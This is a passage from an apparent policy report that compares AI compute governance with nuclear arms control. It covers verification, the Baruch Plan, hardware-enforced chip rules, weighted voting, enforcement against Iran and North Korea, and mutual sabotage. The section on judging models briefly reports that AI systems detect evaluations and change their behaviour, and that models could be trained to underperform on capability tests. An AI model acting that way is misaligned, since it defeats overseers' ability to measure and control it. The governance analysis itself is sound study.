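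Ansari concludes that the tools most needed for a treaty are the least mature. His ratings are one researcher's reading of other people's work, so the details may be wrong, but the pattern is plausible. Governments can already send people into buildings and read electricity meters, but nobody has built a reliable counter that a hostile owner cannot alter. He thinks perfect protection is unnecessary if tampering leaves evidence, as it does with an IAEA seal. A state's laboratories might defeat the protection on a few chips but could hardly do so on thousands unnoticed. A greater danger is a hidden flaw that a government persuades the manufacturer to build into every chip.

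The small number of places to inspect would make verification easier. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power in large clusters and China about 15 percent, so declarations by these two countries could cover about 90 percent of it. However, a rival could use a complete list of chip locations to choose targets, and the same data centres may serve intelligence agencies and armed forces. Coe and Vaynman's reasoning suggests that governments would accept meters at the edge of a site more readily than inspectors with access to the machines.

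Compute also has no fixed equivalent of a significant quantity. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics and changes little, but better methods steadily reduce the computation needed to train a model of a given ability. A developer can also improve an existing model with less than 1 percent of the computation used to train it. A limit on the size of training runs could therefore become too loose within a few years even if every party obeyed it.

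### Judging what a model can do

Testing the models directly might avoid this problem. In a model evaluation, experts give a model tasks such as breaking into a test computer or planning a laboratory procedure, to judge how dangerous its abilities are. Developers and government institutes already run such tests.

The main difference between verifying limits on AI and nuclear safeguards is what the inspector has to know. An inspector with a radiation detector can measure uranium enrichment without knowing how to build a bomb. AI evaluators may need expertise close to the developer's own, because a model may fail a test only because the tester was unskilled. Evaluators can easily confirm that a model has broken into a computer, but to verify a limit on capability, they must confirm that a model could not do so even with better instructions, extra tools or further training.

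*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) rejects evaluations as the main trigger for a pause in AI development because evaluators can't test for dangers that nobody has thought of. The paper, which has a co-author from the campaign group PauseAI, proposes using limits on compute instead.

Rost's *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) also notes that recent AI systems detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. It adds that full access to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, does not solve the problem. Inspecting uranium does not change its enrichment, though a state can still cheat on nuclear safeguards by deceiving the inspector. With AI, the developer could honestly believe a test result that was wrong.

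The need for expertise makes the trade-off worse. The people best able to judge a leading model mostly work for its developer or for that developer's rivals, and they could take what they learned back to their employers. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One found that sharing the more complex nuclear safety technologies required close cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. A neutral agency would face a similar difficulty, since it would probably have to recruit from the same few companies.

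Nuclear inspection can also require weapons experts. The IAEA needed their help in 1993 to check that South Africa had dismantled its bombs, but it could do most of its work without them, whereas evaluations of advanced models need specialists almost from the start. Limits on compute reduce this need but don't remove it. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel lower the compute threshold as training methods improve, using broad tests of ability to decide by how much. Rivals would therefore still have to agree on whose tests to believe.

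## Joint ownership, shared keys and voting rules

A body that decided whose tests to believe would have considerable power over its members, and more if it also ran reactors or data centres. A state that controlled such a body could use it to hold back rivals while continuing its own work. To prevent this, states could own the dangerous facilities jointly, build equipment that runs only when several states authorize it, or divide votes so that no member can decide alone.

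### Common ownership in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and many of its officials expected other countries to build them eventually. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, led a committee on international control. The committee asked for a plan from five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power agency. They included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb. After seven weeks, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) finished *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, now better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

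The consultants rejected a system that relied on inspection alone. An inspector at a national plant would have to judge what its owner intended, because civilian and military production overlap. The system would also need a great many inspectors, whose presence would annoy the host countries, and few good scientists would want to work as police.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed taking the dangerous steps in atomic development out of national hands. An international Atomic Development Authority would run the plants that made fissile material and, according to the chapter reproduced by Atomic Archive, own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium. A government that opened its own uranium mine would then be in violation, whatever its reason. Other states would also have a long warning, since mining comes years before a bomb.

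Countries could keep activities that the consultants classed as safe, such as running small research reactors. The consultants also wanted to let them run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which contained contaminants that the consultants believed would make it hard to use in a bomb. Nobody has shown that denaturing works reliably. The Authority would have had to redraw the line between safe and dangerous work as knowledge improved, and to do its own research so that it could recognise misuse.

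Even under common ownership, the Authority's plants would have stood in particular countries, whose governments could have sent soldiers to seize them. The consultants estimated that a government that did so would need about a year to make enough bombs to pose a serious threat, and they expected the other members to go to war in the meantime. A later United Nations version would have spread plants and stockpiles among countries so that no government could gain a military advantage by seizing those on its territory. Security would have depended on the other members' ability to respond, as it does with Deudney's recessed arsenals. The Authority's ownership would mainly have ensured that those members could not mistake a seizure for something innocent.

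At first, however, all the working plants would have been in the United States. The consultants told American readers that their country would therefore still be ahead if the scheme collapsed halfway. The plan would have transferred raw materials first, then production plants, and finally work on explosives. It would also have released information in stages. Acheson's committee estimated that the information other governments needed for the negotiations might shorten a capable country's five-year bomb programme by up to a year. The committee left open when the United States would stop making bombs.

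### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. A history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, describes enforcement as his one major change to the plan. The consultants who drafted it had avoided the subject because they did not want to imply distrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch thought their plan provided only a warning, and he wanted punishment for violations to be certain.

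Baruch's speech of 14 June 1946, in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), listed five offences, from possessing a bomb to obstructing the Authority. The UN Security Council would decide on punishment, but any of its five permanent members could veto a decision. He proposed to remove the veto in atomic matters, saying "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He argued that there would be no time for long debate, because a country that seized a plant might produce a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

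A year earlier, during the drafting of the UN Charter, the United States had itself insisted on a veto. The administration did not want to let other countries order American forces into action, and it doubted that Congress would agree to that.

Acheson's committee had left open when the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones. Baruch said it would do so only after the controls and punishments were working. He offered to share further information once the Authority existed and to hand over control of American facilities in stages after that, but he gave no date for the last stage. Craig's claim that the United States would have handed over no material or information until inspection was complete therefore overstates the condition.

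A less famous change weakened common ownership itself. A mining engineer in Baruch's delegation doubted that an international body could manage the world's uranium, and mining executives lobbied against the idea. Baruch therefore spoke of the Authority's "dominion" over raw materials and let the form of control vary from one deposit to another. Mine owners found this easier to accept, but where mines stayed under national control, inspectors would again have to check what happened to the ore.

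### Why each side refused

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, responded five days later by proposing a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require the destruction of existing ones within three months, with a system of control to follow. The United States would therefore have to give up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have to stop its own work and admit foreign inspectors while the United States kept its bombs, and then trust the Americans to give them up.

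American officials had military reasons for keeping the bombs until the end. By April 1946 the US Army had discharged nearly seven million soldiers, while the Soviet Union still had large armies in Europe. Vannevar Bush, a scientific adviser on Acheson's committee, warned that an immediate transfer would leave the Soviet Union stronger. A paper for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, which the State Department later published, said no realistic inspection system was in sight yet. In July Truman told Baruch not to throw away the American gun until the rest of the world could not arm.

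Gromyko objected that international ownership would let the Authority interfere in a country's internal affairs. He also thought removing the veto would undermine the agreement among great powers on which the United Nations depended. Craig suggests a more immediate reason for refusing. The Soviet Union had begun its own bomb project, and both governments knew it, so signing would have exposed it to punishment it could not veto.

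Gentler terms probably would not have been enough. The Soviet papers in Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the negotiations closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. But the United States never tested this by offering a plan that kept the veto or set a date for giving up its bombs. Hatz reports that Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, also blame excessive secrecy and domestic political manoeuvring for the plan's failure.

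### The vote of December 1946

The Atomic Energy Commission adopted its first report, which largely followed the American plan, on 30 December 1946. The vote was ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper account by Kihss (1946, reproduced in *1946*), that evening's cable *Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs* (1946), and Truman's message published by the Truman Library (1947).

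Craig places the Soviet abstention in a final Security Council vote in late 1946, but these records show that it took place in the Commission. The Council was still discussing the Commission's report on 14 February, as the record of the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947) shows. The two bodies are easy to confuse because the Commission consisted of the Council's eleven members and Canada. The difference matters because the Commission could only make recommendations. The Soviet Union used its veto in 1948, when the Council voted on whether to approve the Commission's reports.

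Kihss was too hopeful in describing the veto over punishments as the only major disagreement left, since the two sides also disagreed about ownership, inspection and when to destroy the bombs. They had come closer on the veto, however, because Gromyko accepted that inspectors could make suitable day-to-day decisions by majority vote and insisted on the veto only for sanctions.

The result also helps explain why he insisted. The Soviet Union could rely on only one other vote out of twelve, so majority rule would have bound it to whatever the United States and its friends decided. Hatz cites a similar warning about AI from Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead.

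Emery-Xu and colleagues would revive the idea of international control for new technologies. An AI agreement could copy the consultants' most useful rule by letting only a joint body run data centres above a certain size. Any other centre of that size would then be a violation, whatever its purpose. But in 1946 there was hardly any civilian atomic industry to take over, whereas the largest AI data centres already belong to private companies and serve many customers. Governments would have to buy out a profitable industry or exempt most of it, and inspectors would again have to judge what each exempted centre was for.

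### Chips that need several signatures

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called FlexHEG, in which AI chips could enforce an agreement themselves. This would make it harder for a host government to misuse chips it had seized. Each chip would sit in a sealed case with a second processor that could read everything going in or out and stop the chip from working. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys and could also blow tiny fuses to ruin the chip.

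The second processor would follow rules written in its software. The power to change those rules could belong to the chip's owner alone or to a group of states. If states shared that power, each would hold a secret digital key and sign the updates it approved. The chip would install only updates with enough valid signatures. An agreement might require signatures from both the United States and China, or from four-fifths of all members. It could use the same method to require several states to approve a large training run, which is a form of Deudney's concurrent authority.

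This would prevent a government from quietly loosening the limit on its own chips, even though it housed them. A government that seized an atomic plant in 1946 would have had a working plant. Sealed chips would still follow the old rules after a government seized them, and breaking the seals might make them unusable.

Shared keys could also make a leading state less threatening. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the leading state could let a rival run the leader's best model on sealed chips in the rival's territory. The rival could use the model privately, and the leader could not withdraw it, but the rival could not copy it or remove its safeguards. This access might reduce the rival's fear of being left behind, if the rival trusted the chips.

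The design depends heavily on whether its seals can resist a government's laboratories. Petrie and colleagues think some version of it is feasible but accept that early versions may be less secure. They want the design to be open so that every party can examine it, and they want the parties to monitor the supply chain. But the rules would apply only to chips that contained the device. A state could still use older chips or make unsealed ones in its own factories, so other states would need the kinds of chip monitoring already described.

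A chip can enforce only a rule that its software can test, so limits on a model's abilities face the same difficulties as model evaluation. Petrie and colleagues propose that chips test a model during training and stop the training if its abilities pass a set level. They concede that a developer might train the model to do badly on the tests on purpose, and that nobody yet knows how to rule this out.

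The updates also create a political problem. The chips might have to install a new software version every three months or stop working. If each update needed both American and Chinese signatures, either government could shut down both countries' sealed chips by refusing to sign. The threat would favour whichever government had more computing power outside the system.

The members could instead keep the old rules in force when they failed to agree. This would remove the threat, but a security flaw or an outdated limit might then remain for years. They might also require fewer signatures for repairs than for new limits, although a government could try to hide a policy change inside a repair. Petrie and colleagues also consider permanently guaranteeing certain uses, so that no later majority could forbid them.

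### Intelsat and weighted votes

A rule about how many signatures to require is a voting rule, and members that contribute different amounts will rarely accept equal votes. Intelsat, which built the first worldwide system of communications satellites, dealt with this problem for decades. The United States and a group of mostly Western countries founded it in 1964. Comsat, an American company, managed the system and began with 61 percent of the votes. On important matters, a proposal needed votes exceeding Comsat's share by at least 12.5 percentage points. Comsat therefore needed support from other members, such as Britain and West Germany, which held 14.5 percent between them. The other members could not pass anything without Comsat's votes.

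Permanent agreements replaced this arrangement in 1973. They tied each member's share to its use of the system and capped each member's vote at 40 percent. An important decision could pass with the support of at least four board members holding two-thirds of the votes. It could also pass if all but three board members agreed, whatever their shares. On its own, a member with 40 percent could block the first route but not the second, so it no longer had a veto. As other countries used the satellites more, the American share fell to about a quarter in the 1980s.

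In 2025, William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar proposed Intelsat as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people at most intellectual work. They thought a body that sold services and shared ownership was a better precedent than a weapons programme or a physics laboratory, because AGI would have mainly commercial uses. They argued that the United States and its allies would both gain more from such a project than if the United States acted alone.

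Intelsat is good evidence that a leading state can accept a falling share of control, at least among friendly states. It is weaker evidence about rivals, because the Soviet Union helped found a competing organisation in 1971 and joined Intelsat only in 1991. The United States also had less to fear from losing a vote about satellites than it would from losing one about advanced AI.

Tying shares to use helps when power shifts, because a rising member gains votes without having to demand a new treaty. But in an AI project it could also reward whichever member expanded fastest, which is the behaviour that limits are meant to discourage. Shares alone would not protect the partners if all the data centres were in one country. The partners would also need some control over the equipment, which shared keys might provide.

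### Who can decide, and who can block

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures power by how often a member can change the result. The calculation considers every combination of members with enough votes to pass a proposal. A member is critical to a combination if the combination would fail without it. The member's index is the number of combinations to which it is critical, divided by the sum of these numbers for all members.

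Suppose A has 51 percent of the votes, B has 29 and C has 20. Under simple majority, A can pass anything alone and the others can pass nothing without it, so A has all the power. At a threshold of 67 percent, three combinations succeed: A with B, A with C, and all three together. A member is critical to a combination if it would fail without that member's votes. A is critical in all three, while B and C are critical in one each. Power is each member's share of these five critical positions, so A has 60 percent and B and C have 20 percent each.

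If the threshold rises to 75 percent, A and C together have only 71 percent and can no longer pass a proposal. A and B are critical in both remaining winning combinations, and C is critical in neither. The last column of the table shows how many of the eight ways the three members can vote would pass a proposal.

| Votes needed | Power of A | Power of B | Power of C | Members with a veto | Ways to pass |
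|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | 100% | 0% | 0% | A | 4 of 8 |
| 67% | 60% | 20% | 20% | A | 3 of 8 |
| 75% | 50% | 50% | 0% | A and B | 2 of 8 |
| 100% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | All | 1 of 8 |

The higher thresholds protect the others from A but make deadlock more likely. If each member were equally likely to support or oppose a proposal, half of all proposals would pass under a simple majority and one in eight under unanimity. A higher threshold can also hurt the weakest member, as when C loses all its power because the threshold rises from 67 to 75. Luxembourg was in C's position in the early European Economic Community. It had one of 17 votes, and proposals from the Commission needed 12. The other members each had an even number of votes, so their votes could never add up to exactly 11, the only total at which Luxembourg's vote would have decided the outcome.

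Any threshold high enough to stop A from deciding alone also gives it a veto, because B and C have only 49 percent between them. A cap on votes can avoid this. If A were capped at 40 percent, and B and C split the 11 points it lost equally, the votes would be 40, 34.5 and 25.5 percent. Any two members could then pass a proposal by simple majority. All three would have equal power, and proposals would still pass in four of the eight possible combinations of yes and no votes. But B and C could now outvote A, a risk the United States refused to take in 1945 and the Soviet Union refused in 1946.

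The index also assumes that members vote independently. If B always votes with its ally A, the two can pass anything at a threshold of 67 or 75, and C can block them only if the threshold is above 80. A state that faces a stable bloc, as the Soviet Union did, therefore has good reason to demand a veto even when the formal rules look balanced.

The harm a deadlock does depends on what happens when a vote fails. A failed vote prevents a dangerous training run if members must agree before anyone starts one, but it protects a violator if they must agree before punishing a violation. An agreement could therefore require near-unanimity to permit a dangerous act and a much smaller majority to send inspectors. It is harder to set a threshold for changing a limit, because a high one keeps members from gradually weakening the limit but also from tightening it when technical progress has made it too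 loose.

When only two rivals vote, any rule that stops either from deciding alone gives both a veto, so a better voting rule cannot prevent deadlock. Other members could break a tie between the United States and China, but each power would accept this only if it expected those members to vote against its rival at least sometimes.

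## What happens when a state breaks the rules

A vote to punish a violation has little effect unless governments then act on it. The nuclear regime has an established procedure for suspected violations. IAEA inspectors report something they cannot explain, and the state gets a chance to explain it. If the agency's board of 35 governments is not satisfied, it can find the state in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council. Only the Council can oblige every country to impose sanctions, and it can authorise force.

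A case can stall anywhere along this route. Inspectors usually find traces of nuclear material or gaps in the records, rather than a bomb. These might have an innocent cause, and a state that refuses to cooperate can keep the question open for years. The board must then vote on incomplete evidence, and its members consider their alliances as well as the facts. In the Council, one permanent member can block any penalty. If the Council does agree, governments still decide how strictly to carry out its orders, because it has no customs officers or troops of its own.

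### Iran before the strikes

The board has reported Iran to the Council twice. It first did so in 2006, after Iran failed to cooperate with an investigation of undeclared nuclear work, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The Council told Iran to stop certain nuclear activities and imposed sanctions in a series of resolutions when Iran refused. Russia and China could have vetoed these resolutions but voted for them.

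The sanctions led to a 2015 agreement between Iran and the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran kept the enrichment programme that the Council had ordered it to suspend, but limited the purity of its uranium to 3.67 percent, enough for power-station fuel, and accepted more inspection. In return, the Council suspended its sanctions.

The negotiators also found a way around the veto, using a mechanism known as snapback. If a party complained that Iran was seriously breaking the agreement, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so the United States, Britain or France could bring the sanctions back, and Russia could no longer protect Iran by itself.

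Iran had no comparable protection against the other parties. In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. European governments objected, but many of their companies left Iran to avoid losing access to American banks and customers. Iran's only effective remedy was to stop complying, and it began to exceed the limits in 2019. The agreement had failed as a constitutional limit because it could not bind the strongest party.

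Iran still cites the American exit from the 2015 nuclear deal. The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), an editorial hostile to Iran, quotes the country's foreign minister as saying that the exit "dealt a profound blow to trust". The editorial replies that Iran then amassed far more highly enriched uranium than any civilian purpose required. The exit explains why Iran stopped observing the deal's limits, but it did not release Iran from its older safeguards agreement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

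### The strikes and the return of sanctions

The second case concerned uranium traces at sites that Iran had never declared. After years of investigation, the board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The board did not report the case to the Council until 9 September 2026, when it voted to do so by 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

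The attacks destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known operating enrichment plants and ended most inspections. An IAEA report of November 2026, published by the Iranian news site Tabnak, describes what happened. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, replied that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. In September he and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for new inspections. Iran declared the Cairo agreement over on 20 November, the day the agency's board passed another resolution on Iran's uranium.

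Meanwhile Britain, France and Germany had triggered snapback, and UN sanctions returned on 27 September 2025. According to NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring*, the sanctions freeze Iranian assets abroad, halt arms deals and penalise work on ballistic missiles. Russia and China could not veto the return of sanctions under snapback, but they could obstruct supervision, which required a committee with a chair and a panel of experts to investigate evasion. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports that they rejected eight candidates for the panel. In September 2026, when the committee still had no chair, they vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate.

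Russia and China deny that the sanctions returned, arguing that the Council's 2015 resolution expired on 18 October 2025. In Tehran Times' *End of the 'unipolar order'*, China's ambassador warns that forcing the sanctions through will damage the Council's credibility. Britain and the United States insist that the sanctions bind every country. The Council's permanent members therefore disagree about whether its orders are in force, and each government can follow the reading it prefers.

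### Inspections in late 2026

According to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026), inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station in the quarter before the board's November meeting. They could not account for the 440.9 kg of uranium, enriched to as much as 60 percent, that the IAEA estimates Iran had before the strikes. That stock would contain up to about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the agency's significant quantity. The agency aims to detect any diversion of such material within a month, but it had been unable to check the stock for about seventeen months. Iran had also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan but never let inspectors in, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

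None of this proves that Iran is building a bomb. Grossi said in October that he saw no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities, Asharq Al-Awsat reported in November. But the agency cannot rule out the diversion of nuclear material.

Iran has attached several conditions to the inspectors' return. In November its deputy foreign minister demanded a permanent end to the war that Israel and the United States had begun in February 2026. Its nuclear chief then argued that the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). Iranian diplomats also claimed that attackers could use inspectors' findings to choose targets. This is an extreme case of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security. A country that has just been bombed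 has reason to fear inspections, but if it is hiding uranium, it can also use that fear as a plausible excuse to refuse them.

### North Korea

North Korea went further than Iran and built a bomb. After the plutonium discrepancy of 1992, the IAEA asked to see two more sites. North Korea refused, and in April 1993 the board found it in non-compliance and reported it to the Council. China opposed sanctions, so the Council only urged North Korea to cooperate. The United States considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon in 1994, but Seoul lies within range of North Korean artillery, and a war could have killed a huge number of people there. The United States instead negotiated a freeze in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors.

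The freeze collapsed in 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret. North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced that it was leaving the treaty. The board reported North Korea to the Council again in 2003, but the Council imposed no sanctions until October 2006, a few days after North Korea's first nuclear test.

| | North Korea | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| First report to the Council | April 1993 | February 2006 |
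| First UN sanctions | October 2006, over 13 years later | December 2006, 10 months later |
| Nuclear programme by then | A tested bomb | Enrichment on a small scale |
| Military attacks on nuclear sites | None | From June 2025 |
| UN panel monitoring sanctions | Ended by a Russian veto in 2024 | Authorised again in 2025 but never appointed |

The Council tightened its sanctions on North Korea for a decade, with Russian and Chinese votes, but North Korea kept its weapons. The last report by the panel monitoring the sanctions confirmed that Russia had broken them in cooperation with North Korea, according to Kenyon (2026), in *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran*. Russia vetoed the panel's renewal that same month. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and other countries have since set up their own monitoring team, but it lacks the UN's authority.

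A government that compared the two cases might conclude that it would be in most danger before it had a bomb, and so should build one quickly and in secret. North Korea's nuclear weapons only partly explain how it was treated, since it could threaten Seoul long before it had them and China did not want it to collapse. But if other states stop threatening force once a violator succeeds, they make a successful breakout more valuable. If the earlier model is right, this makes the limit harder to sustain.

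### Do treaties change what states do?

Two cases cannot show how often treaties work, but *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the research on treaties of all kinds. According to Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders, his team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records to find 224 quantitative evaluations. The team then pooled the 82 better studies in a meta-analysis. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those in other fields, including human rights, the environment and security, mostly did not.

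Hoffman and colleagues also examined the features that negotiators can write into a treaty, and found that only enforcement mechanisms showed any potential to make treaties outside trade and finance more effective. This suggests that adding penalties to an arms treaty might make it work, but does not prove it. Researchers cannot assign treaties to countries at random, and governments may accept penalties mainly where they already intend to comply.

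The team found that when treaties worked, they worked through socialisation and shared norms more than through long-term legal processes. This gives some support to Jervis's view that institutions influence leaders by shaping their habits and expectations.

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom warned against judging treaties by how often states obey them. Other scholars had observed that states keep most of their treaties without much enforcement, and inferred that enforcement matters little. Downs and his co-authors replied that states may mostly sign treaties that ask little of them. They measured a treaty's depth by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it.

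A country that plans to build 900 missiles will comply perfectly with a limit of 1,000, and the limit will change nothing. A limit of 300 would require it to give up 600 missiles, so it would be much more tempted to cheat, and the penalty would have to be larger too. Limits on dangerous technologies are useful only if they require states to change their plans substantially, so a good record of compliance with modest treaties is a poor guide to whether such limits would last.

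The 2015 agreement with Iran was deep by this measure. Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad and dismantled thousands of centrifuges. It largely kept to the limits until after the United States withdrew the main reward, relief from sanctions. So a deep limit can last for some years if the state benefits from complying, but it can collapse if another party takes those benefits away.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

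Some writers think rivals could restrain one another in AI without a treaty or a council. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls its version mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If one state raced to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, its rivals would have reason to fear that it might lose control of the system, or keep control and use it to dominate them. They would therefore try to disable the project before it was finished, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. A state that expected this would not begin the race.

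The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the condition in which neither nuclear power can attack without being destroyed in return. Hendrycks and colleagues believe MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers, because sabotaging a large AI project is relatively easy. To keep the situation stable, they want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also describes a world of mutual sabotage. It suggests that this may be the default and that the threat of sabotage alone might lead countries to police themselves.

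One important weakness in the comparison with nuclear deterrence is that a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that nobody could miss, while under MAIM a government would have to strike first, based on an estimate of what its rival was about to achieve. Jason Ross Arnold criticises MAIM on these grounds in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). A government might attack a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one, since satellites cannot reveal a better training method.

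The parties would also need to know which act would provoke sabotage. A missile launch is a clear event, but AI abilities improve gradually, and each government would be tempted to set the threshold just above the level of its own programme. A low threshold would cover ordinary commercial work, while a high one might leave rivals only weeks to confirm their suspicions and act.

The gravest danger of attacking a data centre is escalation. A large one may serve banks, hospitals and armed forces as well as AI developers, so a nuclear power might treat the attack as the start of a wider war. Building data centres far from cities would save lives in an attack, but it would also make an attack more tempting. Limited sabotage would be less provocative, but it might only delay the project and lead its owner to hide the next one. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq put many more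 people and much more money into a secret weapons programme. Iran's nuclear chief has said his country built underground sites because of American and Israeli threats.

Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that governments will consider sabotage anyway, and that clear warnings are safer than surprise. They mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It decided against an attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The two countries have not fought a nuclear war since, so in that case at least, the United States avoided the risks of an attack and did not suffer the disaster it feared. Superintelligence might give its owner a much greater advantage than China's first bombs did, but a government deciding whether to strike would have to guess the size of that advantage.

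### Does force uphold the rule?

Defenders of the 2025 strikes on Iran can argue that the UN Security Council would never have authorised them and that Iran still has no known nuclear weapon. If a veto protects a violator, governments that refuse to act outside the Council may be unable to act at all. But Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told his board that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate the principles of the UN Charter and the agency's statute. The Arms Control Association calls the strikes illegal.

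It also matters who the attackers are. Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and is widely believed to have nuclear weapons. When it bombed Osirak, the Security Council condemned the attack unanimously, and the United States voted in favor. In 2025 the United States took part in the bombing and could have vetoed any condemnation. Dalmia argues that the United States has always enforced international rules selectively and that its veto has spared allies such as Israel from sanctions.

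Force can uphold a common rule if the parties have agreed beforehand what counts as a violation and who may respond, and if the states using force accept the same treatment for themselves. The 2025 strikes fell well short of this, and were much closer to the strongest states imposing their will than to enforcement of a shared limit. The board had found a real breach, but it concerned Iran's failure to explain undeclared material, and the finding gave nobody permission to attack. The strikes may have delayed an Iranian bomb, which is one purpose of the rule, but they also led to the loss of the inspections that would show whether Iran was building one.

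MAIM would be less one-sided, since the United States and China could each disable the other's projects. It would resemble the mutual restraint in Deudney's negarchy, but without an agreed rule, and other countries would be subject to whatever thresholds the two powers chose. If the two powers first agreed on a threshold and on inspectors they both trusted, their capacity for sabotage could support a common limit, much as the capacity to rearm supports Deudney's union. Without such an agreement, each would act on its own suspicions about the other.

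## Withdrawal, expiry and amendment

A state that no longer wants to keep a limit can often leave the agreement legally instead of breaking it. Deudney's nuclear union would give every member this right, and most treaties already offer some way out. In a random sample of 234 agreements about economics, the environment, human rights and security, 70 percent let a member withdraw, and 19 percent have an escape clause, which lets a member set aside some duties in difficult times (Koremenos 2016, *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*). Many also expire on a set date. Only 13 agreements, about 6 percent, have none of these features.

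### Why equals keep a right to leave

Helfer (2019), in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*, knew of no international agreement that expressly forbids withdrawal. Some important treaties have no withdrawal clause, and international law presumes that members may not leave these unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. However, nobody could enforce that presumption among great powers without going to war, as the American union did to keep its southern states.

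Governments also have good reasons to want an exit. If a rival cheats and the UN Security Council cannot act, leaving may be the honest party's only remedy. Governments also cannot know how a limit will affect them in twenty years. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), Koremenos found that states use fixed end dates more often when the future is more uncertain and when they are more averse to risk. Her book *The Continent of International Law* reports that over 80 percent of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones have an end date.

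A rising power has a particular interest in an easy exit. If it expects to be much stronger in ten years, a permanent treaty would keep it from winning better terms later. It may demand a larger share at the start in return for giving up the right to leave. A declining power would rather make exit difficult for everyone, because its bargaining position is getting worse.

An exit clause weakens any limit that is meant to be constitutional, because it lets each member end the rule for itself, even though no member can rewrite it for the others. In a treaty between two states, one state's departure ends the treaty for both. The limit therefore lasts only while each member still prefers it to an open contest.

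Leaving openly is much less dangerous than cheating in secret, because the other states have time to respond. In the earlier model of breakout, with a prize of W = 5, a limit can withstand a breakout with a 6 percent chance of success if rivals take six periods to respond, and a 50 percent chance if they respond immediately. An exit clause can give rivals this time if the notice period is long enough for them to prepare and the departing state has not already done most of its work in secret.

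### Four exit clauses

The main nuclear treaties have very similar exit clauses. A member may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have put its "supreme interests" at risk.

| Treaty | Duration | Notice | Must the state give reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years at first; unlimited since 1995 | 3 months, to all members and the Security Council | Yes |
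| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | 6 months | Yes |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Unlimited | 6 months | Yes |
| New START (2010) | 10 years, with one extension of up to 5 | 3 months | Yes |

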